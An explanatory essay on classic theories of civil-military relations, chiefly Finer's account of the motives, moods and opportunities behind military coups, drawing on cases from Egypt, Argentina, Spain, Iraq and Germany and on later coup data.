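# Why armies obey or take over: the classic theories of civil-military relations

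## The question these theories answer

Civil-military relations is the study of how a country's armed forces, civilian government and public deal with one another. *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security Practitioners* (Blankshain, 2020) describes how, in a democracy, the public delegates governing to a government, which in turn delegates the use of force to a military. This second step is dangerous because soldiers must be able to overpower a state's enemies to protect it, and soldiers who can do that can usually overpower the state as well. This is the guardian problem, named after the Roman poet Juvenal's question about who will guard the guards.

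The American political scientist Peter Feaver (1996) gave the problem its modern wording in *The Civil-military Problematique*. He wrote that a country wants a military strong enough to carry out any order civilians might give and obedient enough to do only what they have authorised. Keeping the army weak does not solve the problem, because it replaces the danger of a takeover with the danger of defeat. A strong army can also harm its own country without taking over. Blankshain repeats Feaver's other worries, that soldiers may drain the country of resources, drag it into wars it never chose, or quietly pursue their own interests while resisting civilian direction.

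Three books founded the modern study of the problem: Samuel Huntington's *The Soldier and the State* (1957), Morris Janowitz's *The Professional Soldier* (1960) and Samuel Finer's *The Man on Horseback* (1962). Finer thought that, given what armies have at their disposal, the puzzle is why they ever obey. People tend to assume that soldiers naturally obey civilians, so they treat each takeover as an accident and expect things to return to normal. Finer could find no argument for this assumption.

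To support this, he counted the sovereign states that existed by 1955, leaving out very small ones such as Liechtenstein and San Marino, and got 79. By his count, 32 of the 51 states that already existed in 1917 had since had a military coup, as had 13 of the 28 younger ones, for a total of 45. The figure is rough, because his breakdown by date of independence adds up to 46 and includes "some form or other" of military intervention for the older states. Still, more than half of these states had been affected in a little over forty years. He also listed 11 military dictatorships in power when he wrote, including Spain, Portugal, Egypt, Pakistan and South Korea.

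### What armies have and what they lack

Finer credits armies with three political advantages over any civilian body: better organisation, a standing as a national symbol, and the weapons.

Finer gives most of his attention to organisation. An army has a central command that can take back any power it delegates. It has a hierarchy of ranks, and soldiers owe obedience to the rank, whoever holds it. Heavy penalties enforce its discipline, up to death for desertion on active service. Its own signals network lets units hundreds of miles apart act on one decision. It also has *esprit de corps*, the sense of belonging that uniforms, barracks life and regimental history build in recruits. Armies have these features because they must fight as a unit, but the same features help them seize a radio station in a coup. Finer notes that the Catholic Church has all five, and a firm or a civil service may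 too, but their members can leave and the penalties for disobedience are weak.

He claims that even a badly run army is more tightly organised than any civilian group, but he infers this from the purpose of armies and doesn't measure how organised any of them are. The claim also treats the armed forces as a single actor, which doesn't fit some of his own cases. In November 1961, for example, Ecuador's army and air force clashed over who should be the next president.

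The symbolic advantage comes from the virtues people associate with soldiering, such as courage, self-denial and patriotism. Its strength varies by country and period. Germans and Japanese greatly admired their armies up to 1945, while Egyptians looked down on soldiering until 1952. In France after 1815 the public thought soldiers coarse and brutal, but fifty years later middle-class families hoped to marry their daughters to officers. Finer says very little about weapons, presumably because it is obvious that nobody else in the country has anything comparable.

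But he argues that soldiers lack the skills to run any but the simplest society, and that they lack the moral right to rule.

Finer's evidence that soldiers lack the skills to govern comes partly from the makeup of cabinets. Even regimes commonly called military dictatorships relied on civilians. In March 1961 soldiers held 7 of 16 cabinet posts in Iraq, and Finer gives 3 of 14 for Pakistan and 6 of 18 for Spain. Peru tried an all-military cabinet in 1948, with colonels in charge of health, education and justice, and gave it up within two years. Finer also points to the Allied occupation of Germany after 1945, where the American army had to recruit civilian specialists in law, finance and public health despite ample resources and a cooperative population. The army was good at repairing water mains but much worse at choosing suitable mayors.

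This weakness matters less in simpler societies. In a country of subsistence farmers with few roads, a government needs to provide little beyond order and communications, and an army may be better equipped to do that than anyone else.

Finer puts more weight on the military's lack of an accepted right to rule. If a government claims power because it is the strongest, any rival who becomes stronger can claim power on the same grounds. Iraq, for example, went through six coups between 1936 and 1941. Juntas therefore hurry to hold plebiscites or announce that they are only caretakers, because once they have some accepted right to govern, anyone who plots against them is a rebel.

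The other reason is that ruling by force takes a lot of effort. Finer imagines a village schoolmaster who can rely only on physical force. He must drive to each house, drag the children out, beat a few of them to impress the rest, and hold the class in their seats, while the children look for every chance to defy him or get rid of him. He spends hardly any of the day teaching. Now suppose the children accept that he has a right to their attendance and that they have a duty to turn up. He can teach nearly all day and rarely has to punish anyone. He is no stronger than before, but getting the children to obey now takes him almost no effort. A junta without authority has to keep forcing people to obey, as the schoolmaster did at first.

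Both weaknesses, though, mainly affect an army's ability to govern. They explain fairly well why soldiers seldom rule openly for long, but less well why soldiers refrain from replacing one set of politicians with another, which takes no administrative talent. Part of Finer's answer is that where people are strongly attached to their civilian institutions (he calls this a high political culture), they would regard even pressure from the army as usurpation. Where the attachment is weak, he concedes, the lack of a legitimate claim to rule has not been a serious handicap. So in a poor country where people have little attachment to their institutions, neither weakness restrains the army much, and whether it intervenes depends heavily on what its officers believe and want.

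### Control, intervention, coup

*Civilian control* means that politically responsible civilians decide government policy and the armed forces carry it out. It is narrower than democracy. Finer insists that Soviet-type regimes subordinated their soldiers to civilians as thoroughly as Britain or the United States did, perhaps more so. It is also separate from good policy. Desch (1999), in *Civilian Control of the Military*, points out that American officers had grave doubts about the Vietnam War but obeyed the orders that led to disaster, whereas Charles de Gaulle was right to break with the Vichy government in 1940 but set a bad precedent by doing so.

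Desch judges whether a country has civilian control by checking who gets their way when civilians and soldiers disagree. If civilians win most of the time, control is firm. He admits that this can be hard to judge, because either side may overstate its opening position and an apparent compromise may be a victory for one side. But the test can detect weakened control that counting coups would miss. In the 1990s, he saw hardly any risk of a coup in the United States or Russia, yet he judged that civilian control had weakened in both.

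Finer uses *military intervention* to mean that the armed forces impose their own policies or people on a state in place of those of the recognised civilian authorities. The definition covers pressure behind the scenes as well as tanks in the street. It also covers inaction, as when an army stays in barracks after its government calls for help.

A *coup* is an illegal attempt by soldiers or other state insiders to seize executive power. It is the most visible form of military intervention, though Eschenauer-Engler and Herre (2026) report in *Coup leaders* that civilians lead a small number of coups. Researchers usually count a coup as successful if the plotters or their agents hold power for at least seven days, a rule from the data set that Powell and Thyne (2011) introduced in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*. Powell and Thyne still update the data set, and their latest provisional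 entry is an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026. A larger register, the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, has 1,161 entries from 1945 to early 2026, made up of 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. These figures count events, while Finer counted countries, so comparing them does not show a trend.

The distinction between the state and the government of the day causes more trouble than any of these definitions. The *state* is the lasting political community, with its territory, laws and institutions. The *government of the day* is whoever currently holds office. Officers commonly think of themselves as servants of the state, and most of the time this makes no practical difference, because serving the state means obeying the government. Trouble starts when officers conclude that the government is harming the state. Hans von Seeckt, who commanded the German army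 in the early 1920s, said that the army's task was to preserve the unity of the Reich, and that anyone who compromised this was the army's enemy, whichever side they came from. In 1952 General Douglas MacArthur, whom President Truman had dismissed the year before, called it a new and dangerous idea that soldiers owe their first loyalty to "those who temporarily exercise the authority of the Executive Branch".

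Finer thought MacArthur's own view was the dangerous one, because officers who separate the nation from its government soon form their own idea of what the nation needs and are then close to imposing it.

But some armies officially teach this distinction. The American army's list of loyalties starts with the Constitution, followed by the service, the unit and fellow soldiers, and does not mention the president (NDU Press, 2017). Soldiers may well owe loyalty to a constitution, but Finer's point still holds if we read it as a warning against generals deciding for themselves what the constitution requires, against the courts and the elected government.

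### Three authors and three worries

Samuel Huntington (1927–2008) was an American political scientist who spent most of his career at Harvard and published *The Soldier and the State* when he was about thirty. Coups did not much concern him. In a line that Desch quotes, he wrote that the problem in a modern state is the relationship between the expert and the politician. The Cold War had made this problem pressing. The United States had been used to raising an army when war came, but deterring the Soviet Union required large permanent forces and a big professional officer corps, as Huntington later explained in *Power, Expertise and the Military Profession*. He doubted that his country was ready for this. In *Civilian Control and the Constitution* (1956), he argued that the Constitution, which its framers had designed to secure civilian control, now got in the way of it. He also thought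 that a liberal, individualistic society would have to become more like its military to be safe. His theory therefore both predicts and prescribes. It prescribes objective control, a bargain in which officers get autonomy in military matters and stay out of politics.

Morris Janowitz (1919–1988), a sociologist who taught at the universities of Michigan and Chicago, asked who officers are, what they do and what they believe. He was concerned with how to settle international problems using less force, and how to strengthen civilian control without destroying the profession's autonomy. *The Professional Soldier* is mainly a portrait of the American military elite, and Janowitz bases his advice on it. He wanted a "constabulary" force, always ready and sparing with violence, whose officers understand politics and stay close to the society they serve. According to *The Continuing Relevance of Morris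 Janowitz’s The Professional Soldier*, political scientists and military colleges have made more use of Huntington, while sociologists have made more use of Janowitz and have more often tried to replicate his findings.

Samuel Finer (1915–1993) was born in London to Romanian immigrants, served six years in the Royal Signals during and after the Second World War, and was a professor at Keele when he wrote *The Man on Horseback*. Coups were in the news at the time. In March 1962 alone, soldiers overthrew the governments of Burma, Argentina and Syria. It bothered Finer that scholars had paid so little attention to something so common, and he offered the book as a starting point. He explains and loosely predicts military intervention, but says much less than the two Americans about what a government ought to do. Jay Stanley conceded in his introduction to a later edition that Finer's predictions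 can tell a reader what is plausible but not how probable it is.

Huntington and Janowitz propose ways to organize civil-military relations, mainly for the United States, a rich country where hardly anyone expected a coup. Finer is the better guide to whether a particular army is likely to intervene in politics, and his chapters take up the relevant questions in a sensible order.

Finer starts with the officers' disposition, meaning what they want and whether they are in the mood to act on it. If they have no wish to intervene, a crisis in the capital is much less alarming. If they do, the next question is whether wars, emergencies or discredited politicians give them an opportunity to succeed. How far they would go, from pressuring ministers to replacing civilian rule, depends largely on the public's attachment to its institutions. Huntington's later work also considers how strong those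 institutions are, because where they are weak, students, unions and clergy also act in politics directly and the army is one contender among several. It then helps to compare the assessment with the record of where coups have happened, since a close study of one officer corps can make almost any outcome look likely. The choice of controls comes last, because the wrong one can do harm. For example, a president who sets up a rival guard against an army that had no intention of intervening may give its officers their first real grievance.

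## Does the army want to intervene? Finer on motive and mood

Finer calls an army's inclination to intervene its *disposition*, and he splits it into motive and mood. A motive is a reason for acting, such as poor pay or a conviction that the politicians are ruining the country. Mood is the emotional state that gets officers to act on that reason. *The Man on Horseback* has a chapter on each (motive, pp. 23–60; mood, pp. 61–71). Finer also warns against assuming that every army is discontented. The most obvious reason soldiers don't intervene is that they want nothing a coup could give them.

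### The saving mission and the interests under it

Officers who seize power nearly always say that the nation was in danger and only the army could save it. António Salazar, Portugal's dictator, gave a polished version of this argument in a speech five years into his rule. He argued that the army's discipline made it the only body that could support a national recovery, because every other force in society was in disorder.

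Such a claim sounds more plausible from soldiers than from a church or a trade union. Soldiers officially stand outside party politics and exist only to defend the state. An army also symbolises independence so strongly that a new country usually creates one before anything else. Officers have to instil national pride in recruits, who would not fight without it. Officers can therefore come to believe sincerely that they have a special tie to the national interest.

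Officers differ widely in what they mean by the national interest. Spanish and Portuguese officers protected landowners and industrialists, while Egyptian officers under Gamal Abdel Nasser attacked them. Argentina's army helped Juan Perón to power in 1943 and drove him into exile in 1955, and by 1961 its generals thought they had a sacred trust to keep his followers out of government. So an observer has to find out whom officers want to save the nation from, as well as whether they feel called to save it.

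Finer admits he knows little about how political ideas get into an army. Commanders usually try to keep political parties out, but the close friendships of military life suit secret networks. He mentions the Freemasons in the Spanish army of 1820, the Black Hand in Serbia and the patriotic societies among Japanese officers after 1930. Historians know little about most of these groups.

Finer finds narrower interests behind the army's talk of the nation. They may be those of a region, a class, the army itself or an officer's own career, and he becomes more suspicious as they narrow.

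Finer calls class the most facile explanation of why armies intervene. Venezuelan officers intervened in favour of the party Acción Democrática in 1945, against it in 1948 and in favour of it again in 1958, and the country's ruling class had surely not changed each time. But in some armies class mattered a great deal. By 1927 about a third of Japan's junior officers were sons of small landowners and shopkeepers. During the Depression they saw their men's families sell daughters to city brokers, and they blamed the big industrial houses and the parties those houses financed.

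Regional loyalty can work in the same way. In 1938, 161 of Yugoslavia's 165 serving generals were Serbs, and the army propped up a royal government that was hostile to the Croats.

The corporate interest is the army's wish to run its own affairs and keep its privileges. It is strongest when officers suspect the government of building a rival force. In 1954 a shipload of arms from Poland reached Guatemala, and officers suspected that President Arbenz meant it for a workers' militia. When rebels invaded that June, Arbenz ordered his chief of staff to arm the militia. The officers refused and soon afterwards demanded that Arbenz resign.

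Personal ambition matters most where the army is one of the few ways for a poor boy to rise. Finer notes that military budgets and pay go up sharply after many coups, and compares this to the bounties that Rome's Praetorian Guard collected. He gives no rule for weighing these interests against each other, and thinks each army has its own mixture of them.

### Ruling or arbitrating

Some officers who believe they have a mission to save the nation think it obliges them to govern. In Japan in the 1930s, the Kodo-ha, an army faction, wanted industrialists and political parties to surrender their privileges to the Emperor, and the military to rule in his name. Other officers think they may only arbitrate, stepping in when politicians threaten what the army sees as the nation's permanent interests and then withdrawing. In Spanish public law, a head of state has a similar role, the *poder moderador*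 or moderating power, which is to correct the balance when the other authorities fall out of line.

This difference matters to people living under an army, but it is hard to see in advance because almost every junta claims to be temporary. Egypt's General Neguib announced on the day of the coup, 23 July 1952, that his first step would be to recall parliament. On 8 August he postponed the October elections until February. In December he scrapped the constitution, and the following June Nasser declared a three-year transition. Finer thinks it matters little whether such promises are sincere, because soldiers commonly come to love power they gained so easily.

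Finer gives two examples of officers who kept their word. In Brazil in 1955, a colonel called for a rising to stop the elected president, Juscelino Kubitschek, from taking office. When the acting president refused to let the war minister, General Lott, transfer the colonel, Lott seized Rio de Janeiro and deposed the acting president. Parliament then elected the president of the Senate to serve until Kubitschek's inauguration. In Turkey, General Gürsel overthrew the government in May 1960, promised a new constitution and free elections, and held the elections in October 1961.

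A promised date is therefore weak evidence, since the Egyptian officers had one too. The officers' conduct is better evidence. Lott let parliament fill the vacancy at once, while the Egyptians moved their first deadline within about two weeks. Even a good record is weaker evidence than Finer hoped, because an army that has arbitrated once has learned how easily it can remove a government. In 1964, two years after his book came out, Brazilian officers overthrew President Goulart, and the military held power until 1985.

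### Wounded pride, and the fears that outweigh it

Finer finds mood harder to describe than motive, and he concedes that there is evidence of it for only a handful of armies. It always includes what he calls consciousness of kind, officers' awareness that they are a separate body from civilians. In many cases the only other things needed are a sense among officers that nobody could stop them and a grievance. The grievance may be as ordinary as a dispute over foreign policy, as in some of Syria's coups between 1949 and 1962.

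In a smaller group of cases, Finer sees a fuller pattern, which he takes from the psychology of frustration. After the army suffers a humiliation, its officers grow angry, blame civilians, and then make up for the injury by imposing their will on them. He sums up this mood as "a morbidly acute feeling of injured self-respect".

Officers may feel humiliated by a lost battle, or ashamed to serve a regime that makes their country look ridiculous. After the Pakistani army took power in 1958, General Ayub Khan complained that politicians had turned a sound country into a laughing stock.

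How an army sees itself affects how much it will bear before it intervenes. Officers who think of themselves as the equals of civilians, or even as their inferiors, tend to intervene only after a heavy blow. Greek officers, for example, revolted in 1922 after the Turks drove their troops into the sea at Smyrna. Armies with a morbidly high opinion of themselves react sooner and to smaller provocations. Japanese officers in the 1920s, who saw themselves as heirs of the samurai, resented the parties for cutting the military budget and had to put up with jokes about wearing spurs on a tram.

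This part of the theory can easily become circular. Finer has no separate measure of an army's pride, so he often infers it from the same outbursts he uses it to explain. The idea is safer to use where evidence of pride predates the grievance, as in Japan and imperial Germany.

Officers with a motive and a grievance may still hold back. Professional habits and a belief in civilian supremacy can restrain them. Officers who care for neither may still fear what intervention would do to the army, and Finer describes three such fears (pp. 30–32). The first is that politics in the ranks will ruin the army as a fighting force. Mustafa Kemal, who later founded the Turkish Republic, argued in 1909 that officers had to choose between the army and the ruling party, because an army full of party members could not be first-class. The second is that comrades will fire on one another in a civil war. The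 third is that a failed intervention will cost the army its existence. This happened in Costa Rica in 1948, when José Figueres led a successful revolt, dissolved the army and replaced it with a police force of 1,000 men.

The German army of the 1920s, the Reichswehr, shows how strong these fears can be. Its officers had nearly every motive on Finer's list. In 1921, 23 per cent of them were aristocrats, a larger share than before the war. They hated the Social Democrats, missed their old privileges, and told themselves that civilians had stabbed an unbeaten army in the back. Yet Seeckt, their commander, kept them out of party politics. In a 1923 order he warned that political discord would shatter the army in the hour of danger, and that a civil war would end like the Thirty Years' War, with both sides destroyed. The fear lasted only while circumstances supported it, and within a decade General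 von Schleicher was scheming to use the Nazis for the army's purposes.

### Egypt, Argentina and Spain

Until 1936 the Egyptian army had little to do and little prestige. That year the Wafd, the main nationalist party, opened the Military Academy to poorer recruits, among them Nasser, a postmaster's son. These men resented the effendis, the educated upper class who ran the country and looked down on them.

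In 1942 the British coerced the King, and officers took it as an insult to the nation. In 1948 the army lost the war in Palestine. The officers blamed defective weapons, the royal court and the senior commanders in Cairo, and for the first time civilians taunted the returning troops. The Free Officers, a small conspiracy of junior officers, then regrouped and seized power in July 1952.

An observer in 1949 could have known most of this without discovering the conspiracy. The academy had changed whom it admitted, and a generation of officers from outside the ruling class now blamed that class for a defeat. This was a serious warning of a coup, but not of its timing, and the coup came more than three years later. The evidence for the officers' mood is weaker than the evidence for the social change. Finer draws it largely from a history that Rashed el-Barawy published in Cairo in the year of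 the coup, when a story of brave soldiers and corrupt courtiers suited the new rulers well.

The Argentine case depends even more on which document one reads. The Grupo de Oficiales Unidos (GOU), or United Officers' Group, was a secret lodge of officers that included Perón, and Finer credits it with seizing power in June 1943. He counts these officers among the morbidly proud. On page 67 he quotes a manifesto that the lodge supposedly circulated a month before the coup: "Civilians will never understand the greatness of our ideal." The manifesto's plan was to remove civilians from government and leave them only work and obedience. Finer adds that the officers were ashamed of a corrupt government, of their country's dependence on the United States and of their own poor equipment, while the public regarded them as something like an occupying army.

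He gives no source for the manifesto. The Argentine education portal educ.ar reproduces a confidential paper of May 1943 in *Documentos atribuidos a la logia militar conocida como GOU* (1943), taken from the historian Robert Potash's edition. The paper's tone is very different from the manifesto's. Its writer argues that the United States is pressing Argentina's neighbours to break Argentine neutrality in the war. He complains that the country's diplomats do not understand Paraguay, and suggests that an axis of Chile, Argentina and Paraguay would restore Argentine primacy in South America. He never discusses who should govern Argentina. The lodge may have written differently for different readers, but this paper is much better evidence of an ordinary nationalist motive than of contempt for civilians.

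Nobody outside the lodge could have read either text in time. The officers' backgrounds were easier to find out. Most army officers came from outside the landed and commercial elite, while naval officers came from inside it. Someone who asked only what "the military" wanted would have missed this difference between the services. The navy never loyally supported Perón's government, and it played the decisive part in overthrowing him in 1955.

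Spain offers the longest record and the best test of Finer's account. In 1931 its army had 21,000 officers, including 690 generals, for some 200,000 men. It took about a quarter of the national budget, yet it was short of equipment, and its officers were badly paid because there were so many of them. Moroccan fighters had defeated it disastrously at Annual in 1921. Finer argues that the officers blamed the politicians and made up for losing in Morocco by defeating their own civilians, first in General Primo de Rivera's coup of 1923 and then in the rising of July 1936 that began the civil war. If disorder had been their real concern in 1936, he argues, they could have offered to help the government instead of plotting against it.

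Finer's main source on the officers' mood is a supplement to a Spanish encyclopedia, published in 1943 under Franco. It claims that the army stoically bore a campaign of humiliation by the Republic and rose only as a sacred duty. Finer knows that this is the victors' version and uses it as an example of their arrogance. It is good evidence of how they wanted to remember 1936, but much poorer evidence of why individual officers joined the rising.

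La Parra-Pérez (2019), in *The Political Economy of the Army in a Nonconsolidated Democracy*, studied that question by following almost 12,000 officers through the military yearbooks of 1931 to 1936 and recording which side each took. Between 1931 and 1933 the war minister, Manuel Azaña, had reformed the army in ways that helped some officers and hurt others. He gave the air force more independence and better pay, revised promotions from the dictatorship years, and abolished the rank of lieutenant general, which left fewer posts to rise to.

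In areas the Republic held, aviators were almost 20 percentage points less likely to rebel than artillerymen. Officers who had recently moved up the promotion list were also less likely to rebel, while those who lost prospects when the top rank disappeared were more likely. Promotions from before 1935 made no significant difference, so gratitude seems to have worn off quickly. Officers whose earlier promotions Azaña had revised were somewhat more likely to rebel, but this result is statistically weak.

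Officers had long quarrelled over promotion. *Fighting Against Democracy* (La Parra-Pérez 2014), an earlier draft of the study, describes how those who fought in Morocco wanted promotion for merit in combat, while those in garrisons at home wanted it strictly by seniority. Nazario Cebreiros, an officer of the time, remarked that defenders of seniority changed their minds once they crossed the strait to Africa. The reforms made the rules more impersonal, but the government kept some discretion, as *It Was Personal* (2019) explains. An officer's prospects still depended partly on who was in office, and in 1936 Azaña was back in power.

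La Parra-Pérez claims only that career interests mattered at the margin, alongside ideology. Officers were also more likely to rebel if their commander did, and less likely in areas where the left had done well in the February election. Members of the Assault Guard, a police force that selected its men for loyalty to the Republic, tended to stay loyal.

All these officers belonged to the army that had lost at Annual, and all lived through the Republic's alleged campaign of humiliation. Wounded pride may therefore help explain why there was a plot, but not why some officers joined it and others did not. In the spring of 1936 an observer would have learned more from promotion lists and the names of unit commanders than from officers' angry speeches. Fear of civil war had restrained the German officers under Seeckt, but it did not stop the Spanish plotters from acting with only part of the army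 behind them.

### The armies that stayed loyal

Finer points out the biggest weakness of his method on page 23. Armies that have intervened explain why at length, while the many that stayed obedient have nothing to explain. He goes on to describe what restrains soldiers, but he bases his account of mood almost entirely on armies that intervened. To find out whether humiliation leads to intervention, we would also have to count the humiliated armies that did not intervene.

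Some armies have not attempted a coup even though they would have seemed dangerous judged by motive and mood, and Finer describes one of them himself. French officers at the time of the Dreyfus affair in the 1890s disliked the Republic, distrusted parliament and kept apart from civilian society. They fought hard to stop civilians from reviewing a military verdict, but they did not conspire against the state. Finer describes their hatred of democracy as a sentiment, not a programme. The American officers who obeyed in Vietnam despite their doubts lost the war and came home to a public that had turned against it, but no coup followed.

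Later researchers tested particular motives on larger numbers of cases. *Corporate Coup-Maker Grievances And Types Of Regime Targets* covers 229 military coups from 1946 to 1970 and tests whether grievances about the army's own interests appear more often in coups against civilian governments than in coups against military ones. It found no significant difference worldwide, and only the Asian coups gave the idea any real support. This suggests that such grievances don't come mainly from civilians mishandling soldiers. This sample, too, contains only coups.

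Tannahill and Deegan (1975), in *Military Intervention in South America*, avoided that problem by including the quiet years. They scored military involvement in politics on a scale of 1 to 12 for ten countries in every year from 1948 to 1967. Higher defence spending went with more intervention (a correlation of 0.27), although they had expected soldiers to intervene more against civilian governments that spent little on defence. They concluded that politically powerful armies extract more money. A large military budget may therefore be a result of past intervention, so it doesn't prove that the officers are content.

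The best predictors were political unrest, demonstrations and a weak governing party, which together accounted for 28 per cent of the variation under civilian rule. Tannahill and Deegan could find no data on officers' attitudes, so their results don't show how much disposition adds.

It also matters which officers hold the grievance. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, object that most data on coups combine two distinct types, those by leading officers and the rest. Finer's cases support this distinction. Egypt's Free Officers blamed the generals in Cairo for the defeat of 1948, and after Indochina and Suez the junior officers of the French army turned on their high command as well as on the politicians. A government that kept its generals happy would still have had reason to worry about its captains and majors.

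## Does it have the chance? Finer on opportunity

Officers who want to intervene usually weigh their chances first. Finer calls the conditions that favour them the *opportunity* and traces these conditions to two sources (pp. 72–85). The first is that the government comes to depend on the army more than usual, because it is at war or cannot keep order without troops. The second is that the army's public standing rises while the politicians' falls. The army's chance is best when both happen at once.

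### When the government needs the army

War usually widens the generals' influence. In the Second World War the American civilian authorities handed the main decisions on strategy to the Chiefs of Staff and gave them a share in running the economy. In Japan soldiers had the final say on all policy from 1937, through a Liaison Committee whose three-man secretariat included two officers. Generals Hindenburg and Ludendorff, who ran Germany's war effort from 1916, got their way by threatening to resign, and so drove out Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg. The British government had to struggle to make its generals resign, and Prime Minister Lloyd George seriously feared that they would form a cabal and overthrow his war cabinet.

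Finer thinks a cold war has a similar effect, because defence spending affects the whole economy and civilians can no longer judge military questions for themselves. But none of these armies used the war to seize power outright. Their generals gained influence over a government, which is much less than a chance to remove it.

At home, a government may need the army as a police force. This need is greatest in what Finer calls an *overt crisis*, when several rival movements are ready to use violence and are so evenly matched that relying on one of them would provoke violence from the rest. The government can then rely only on the army.

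Germany was in this position after the Kaiser fell in November 1918. Friedrich Ebert, the Social Democrat who led the provisional government, faced mutinous troops, angry monarchists, the revolutionary Spartakists, and unpredictable councils of soldiers and workers. That month he reached an understanding, known as the Ebert–Groener pact, with General Wilhelm Groener of the High Command. The government would supply the army, bring it home and discourage indiscipline, and the army would defend the government. In January 1919 government troops crushed the Spartakists.

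By the autumn of 1923, the German government faced separatists in the Rhineland, left-wing risings in Saxony, Thuringia and Hamburg, and insubordinate troops in Bavaria. Chancellor Stresemann found that the army was his only support. Under Article 48, the constitution's emergency clause, the government transferred its powers to the defence minister, which in practice meant Seeckt. Seeckt used them to support the civilian government and gave them up early in 1924. Few generals have had a better opportunity to take power, and the fears that restrained the Reichswehr's officers help to explain why he did not.

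In Spain the quarrels were about regional separatism, the Church, and capital and labour, and these divisions cut across one another. A Catalan separatist, for instance, might be a friend of business or an anarchist. No faction could keep an ally for long, so between 1916 and 1923 no government could survive without the army. Meanwhile officers had formed *juntas de defensa*, a kind of trade union, and brought down one cabinet after another. Antonio Maura, one of the prime ministers, said in despair that those who would not let others govern had better take over the government themselves. General Miguel Primo de Rivera seized power in September 1923.

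This case doesn't fit easily with Finer's description of opportunity as the objective side of the matter. The juntas had done much to wreck the cabinets whose weakness gave Primo de Rivera his chance. An army that wants to intervene can create part of its own opportunity, so anyone judging a crisis should find out how much of the disorder the officers themselves have caused.

A *latent crisis* is quieter and, Finer says, much more common. A small group governs a population that hates it but is too weak to overthrow it. The group depends on soldiers to stay in power, so they gain control over it. In July 1937 the American chargé d'affaires in Bolivia reported to Washington: "President Toro resigned last night after army withdrew its support."

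Finer's main example is Iraq, where a narrow circle of sheikhs, landlords and politicians ruled behind a show of parliamentary government. Students, professional people and the urban poor detested them. Riots in 1948 brought down the government and forced Iraq to repudiate a treaty with Britain. When worse riots came in 1952, the Regent handed the government to the army's chief of staff, who closed the parties and their newspapers. In 1956, during the Suez crisis, the government imposed martial law before anyone took to the streets.

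By July 1958 Nuri as-Said, the prime minister, felt secure enough to order troops to march through Baghdad on their way to Jordan. Their officers, who had been conspiring for three years, seized the capital and killed the King, the Regent and Nuri. The regime collapsed at once.

The Iraqi government had depended on its army for at least ten years before that march. A latent crisis can therefore show that a regime is vulnerable to a coup, but not when the coup will happen. The coup in Iraq happened when it did because an order put armed conspirators in the capital, and a cautious government could have avoided giving that order.

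Finer's last case is the *power vacuum*, where a country has hardly any organised political opinion and nothing stops the army from doing as it likes. He thought such countries were disappearing by 1962, although he still counted Haiti and Paraguay among them. He also includes Iraq during its six coups of 1936 to 1941, when cliques of officers and cliques of politicians kept switching alliances to get one another into office. He believed this would have continued if Britain had not intervened.

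### When the army looks better than the politicians

An army's popularity rises and falls for many reasons, and Finer does not generalise about them beyond noting that anything that discredits civilians helps an ambitious army. People who have not yet lived under military rule tend to imagine soldiers as austere, brisk and honest, unlike the politicians they know.

In his 1923 proclamation, Primo de Rivera listed murders, hold-ups, a falling currency, corrupt customs officials and political meddling in the courts. Finer thinks there was enough truth in the list to explain why Spaniards greeted the coup with wild enthusiasm. But he believes the main reason for the coup, or at least for its timing, was to stop a parliamentary inquiry into the army's disaster in Morocco.

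In Pakistan the politicians' reputation had sunk even lower. During a fight for control of the East Bengal assembly before an election, the opposition had the Speaker certified insane because the Deputy Speaker was on its side. The government's supporters came to the next session armed with pieces of wood and killed the Deputy Speaker. On 7 October 1958 President Mirza scrapped the constitution, abolished the parties and made General Ayub Khan, the army's commander, chief martial law administrator. Three weeks later Mirza resigned and handed Ayub all his powers. None of the politicians resisted.

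Finer relies on the British writer Guy Wint, who admired the army and called the coup a revolution. According to Wint, the army's commanders had twice refused a former governor-general's invitation to set up a dictatorship, so they had an opportunity before they wanted to use it. Wint also wrote that public opinion supported the new regime "after the first few days", when the army had already won, so it is hard to tell from his account how much the army's popularity helped it take power and how much came from its success. By 1962 the educated public was losing its enthusiasm.

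### Putting disposition and opportunity together

Finer combines the army's wishes with its chances to get four situations (pp. 83–84).

| Does the army want to intervene? | Does it have the opportunity? | What Finer expects | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No intervention | Finer names none; Britain in the 1950s would fit |
| Yes | Yes | Intervention | Spain 1923, Iraq 1958 |
| No | Yes | Usually none, but the army may step in reluctantly, by invitation, or as a legal and temporary dictatorship | Germany 1923; Iraq 1952, where the general in charge restored order and resigned after two months |
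| Yes | No | A failed rising | Spain 1932 |

General Sanjurjo, who led the Spanish rising of 1932, knew it would fail but felt bound in honour to try. Finer puts the Kapp Putsch of 1920 in Germany and the generals' revolt of 1961 in Algiers in the same group.

An army that has the chance but not the wish is the hardest of these to identify, because officers who take power like to say that others pushed them into it. Finer offers Pakistan as a possible example of reluctance, but adds in a footnote that some Pakistanis said the reverse, that Ayub pushed and Mirza was reluctant. Ayub said that the army would have had to act if the President had not.

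Burma raises the same doubt. In September 1958 its prime minister, U Nu, announced that he had invited General Ne Win to form a government and prepare free elections. Four days earlier, his home minister had believed the army was planning a coup. Ne Win returned power to civilians two years later, but in 1962 he overthrew them.

The table also makes prediction look easier than it is. The answer to either question can be a matter of degree, and it is easy to judge opportunity by the result and conclude that every failed coup lacked one. Judging opportunity beforehand requires some idea of how a coup succeeds or fails once it has begun, and Finer's chapter has little on this.

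### Do foreign enemies make armies more obedient?

Desch disagrees with Finer about war. He argues that civilians control their soldiers most easily when the main threat is foreign and least easily when it is domestic. A foreign enemy unites the country, tends to bring experienced leaders to power and keeps officers' attention on the frontier. In an age of total war, the army also needs the whole country behind it. A domestic threat divides civilians, who may then compete for the army's support, and turns officers' attention inward.

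Desch gives most weight to domestic threats to the army itself. From least to most important, these are threats to its share of the budget, its autonomy, its cohesion and its existence. If domestic problems don't threaten the army, civilian control is unlikely to suffer.

Desch takes a side in an older dispute. In the 1940s the American political scientist Harold Lasswell warned that a long military crisis would produce a "garrison state" in which specialists in violence ruled. The sociologist Stanislav Andreski thought idle soldiers were the ones who meddled in politics. Desch examined 23 cases, among them the United States, the Soviet Union, Japan and Argentina in different periods, and reports that they broadly support his version of Andreski's view. Civilian control was firm in both superpowers during the Cold War. Argentina, Brazil and Chile faced few foreign threats and many domestic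 ones between the mid-1960s and the early 1980s, and all three came under military rule.

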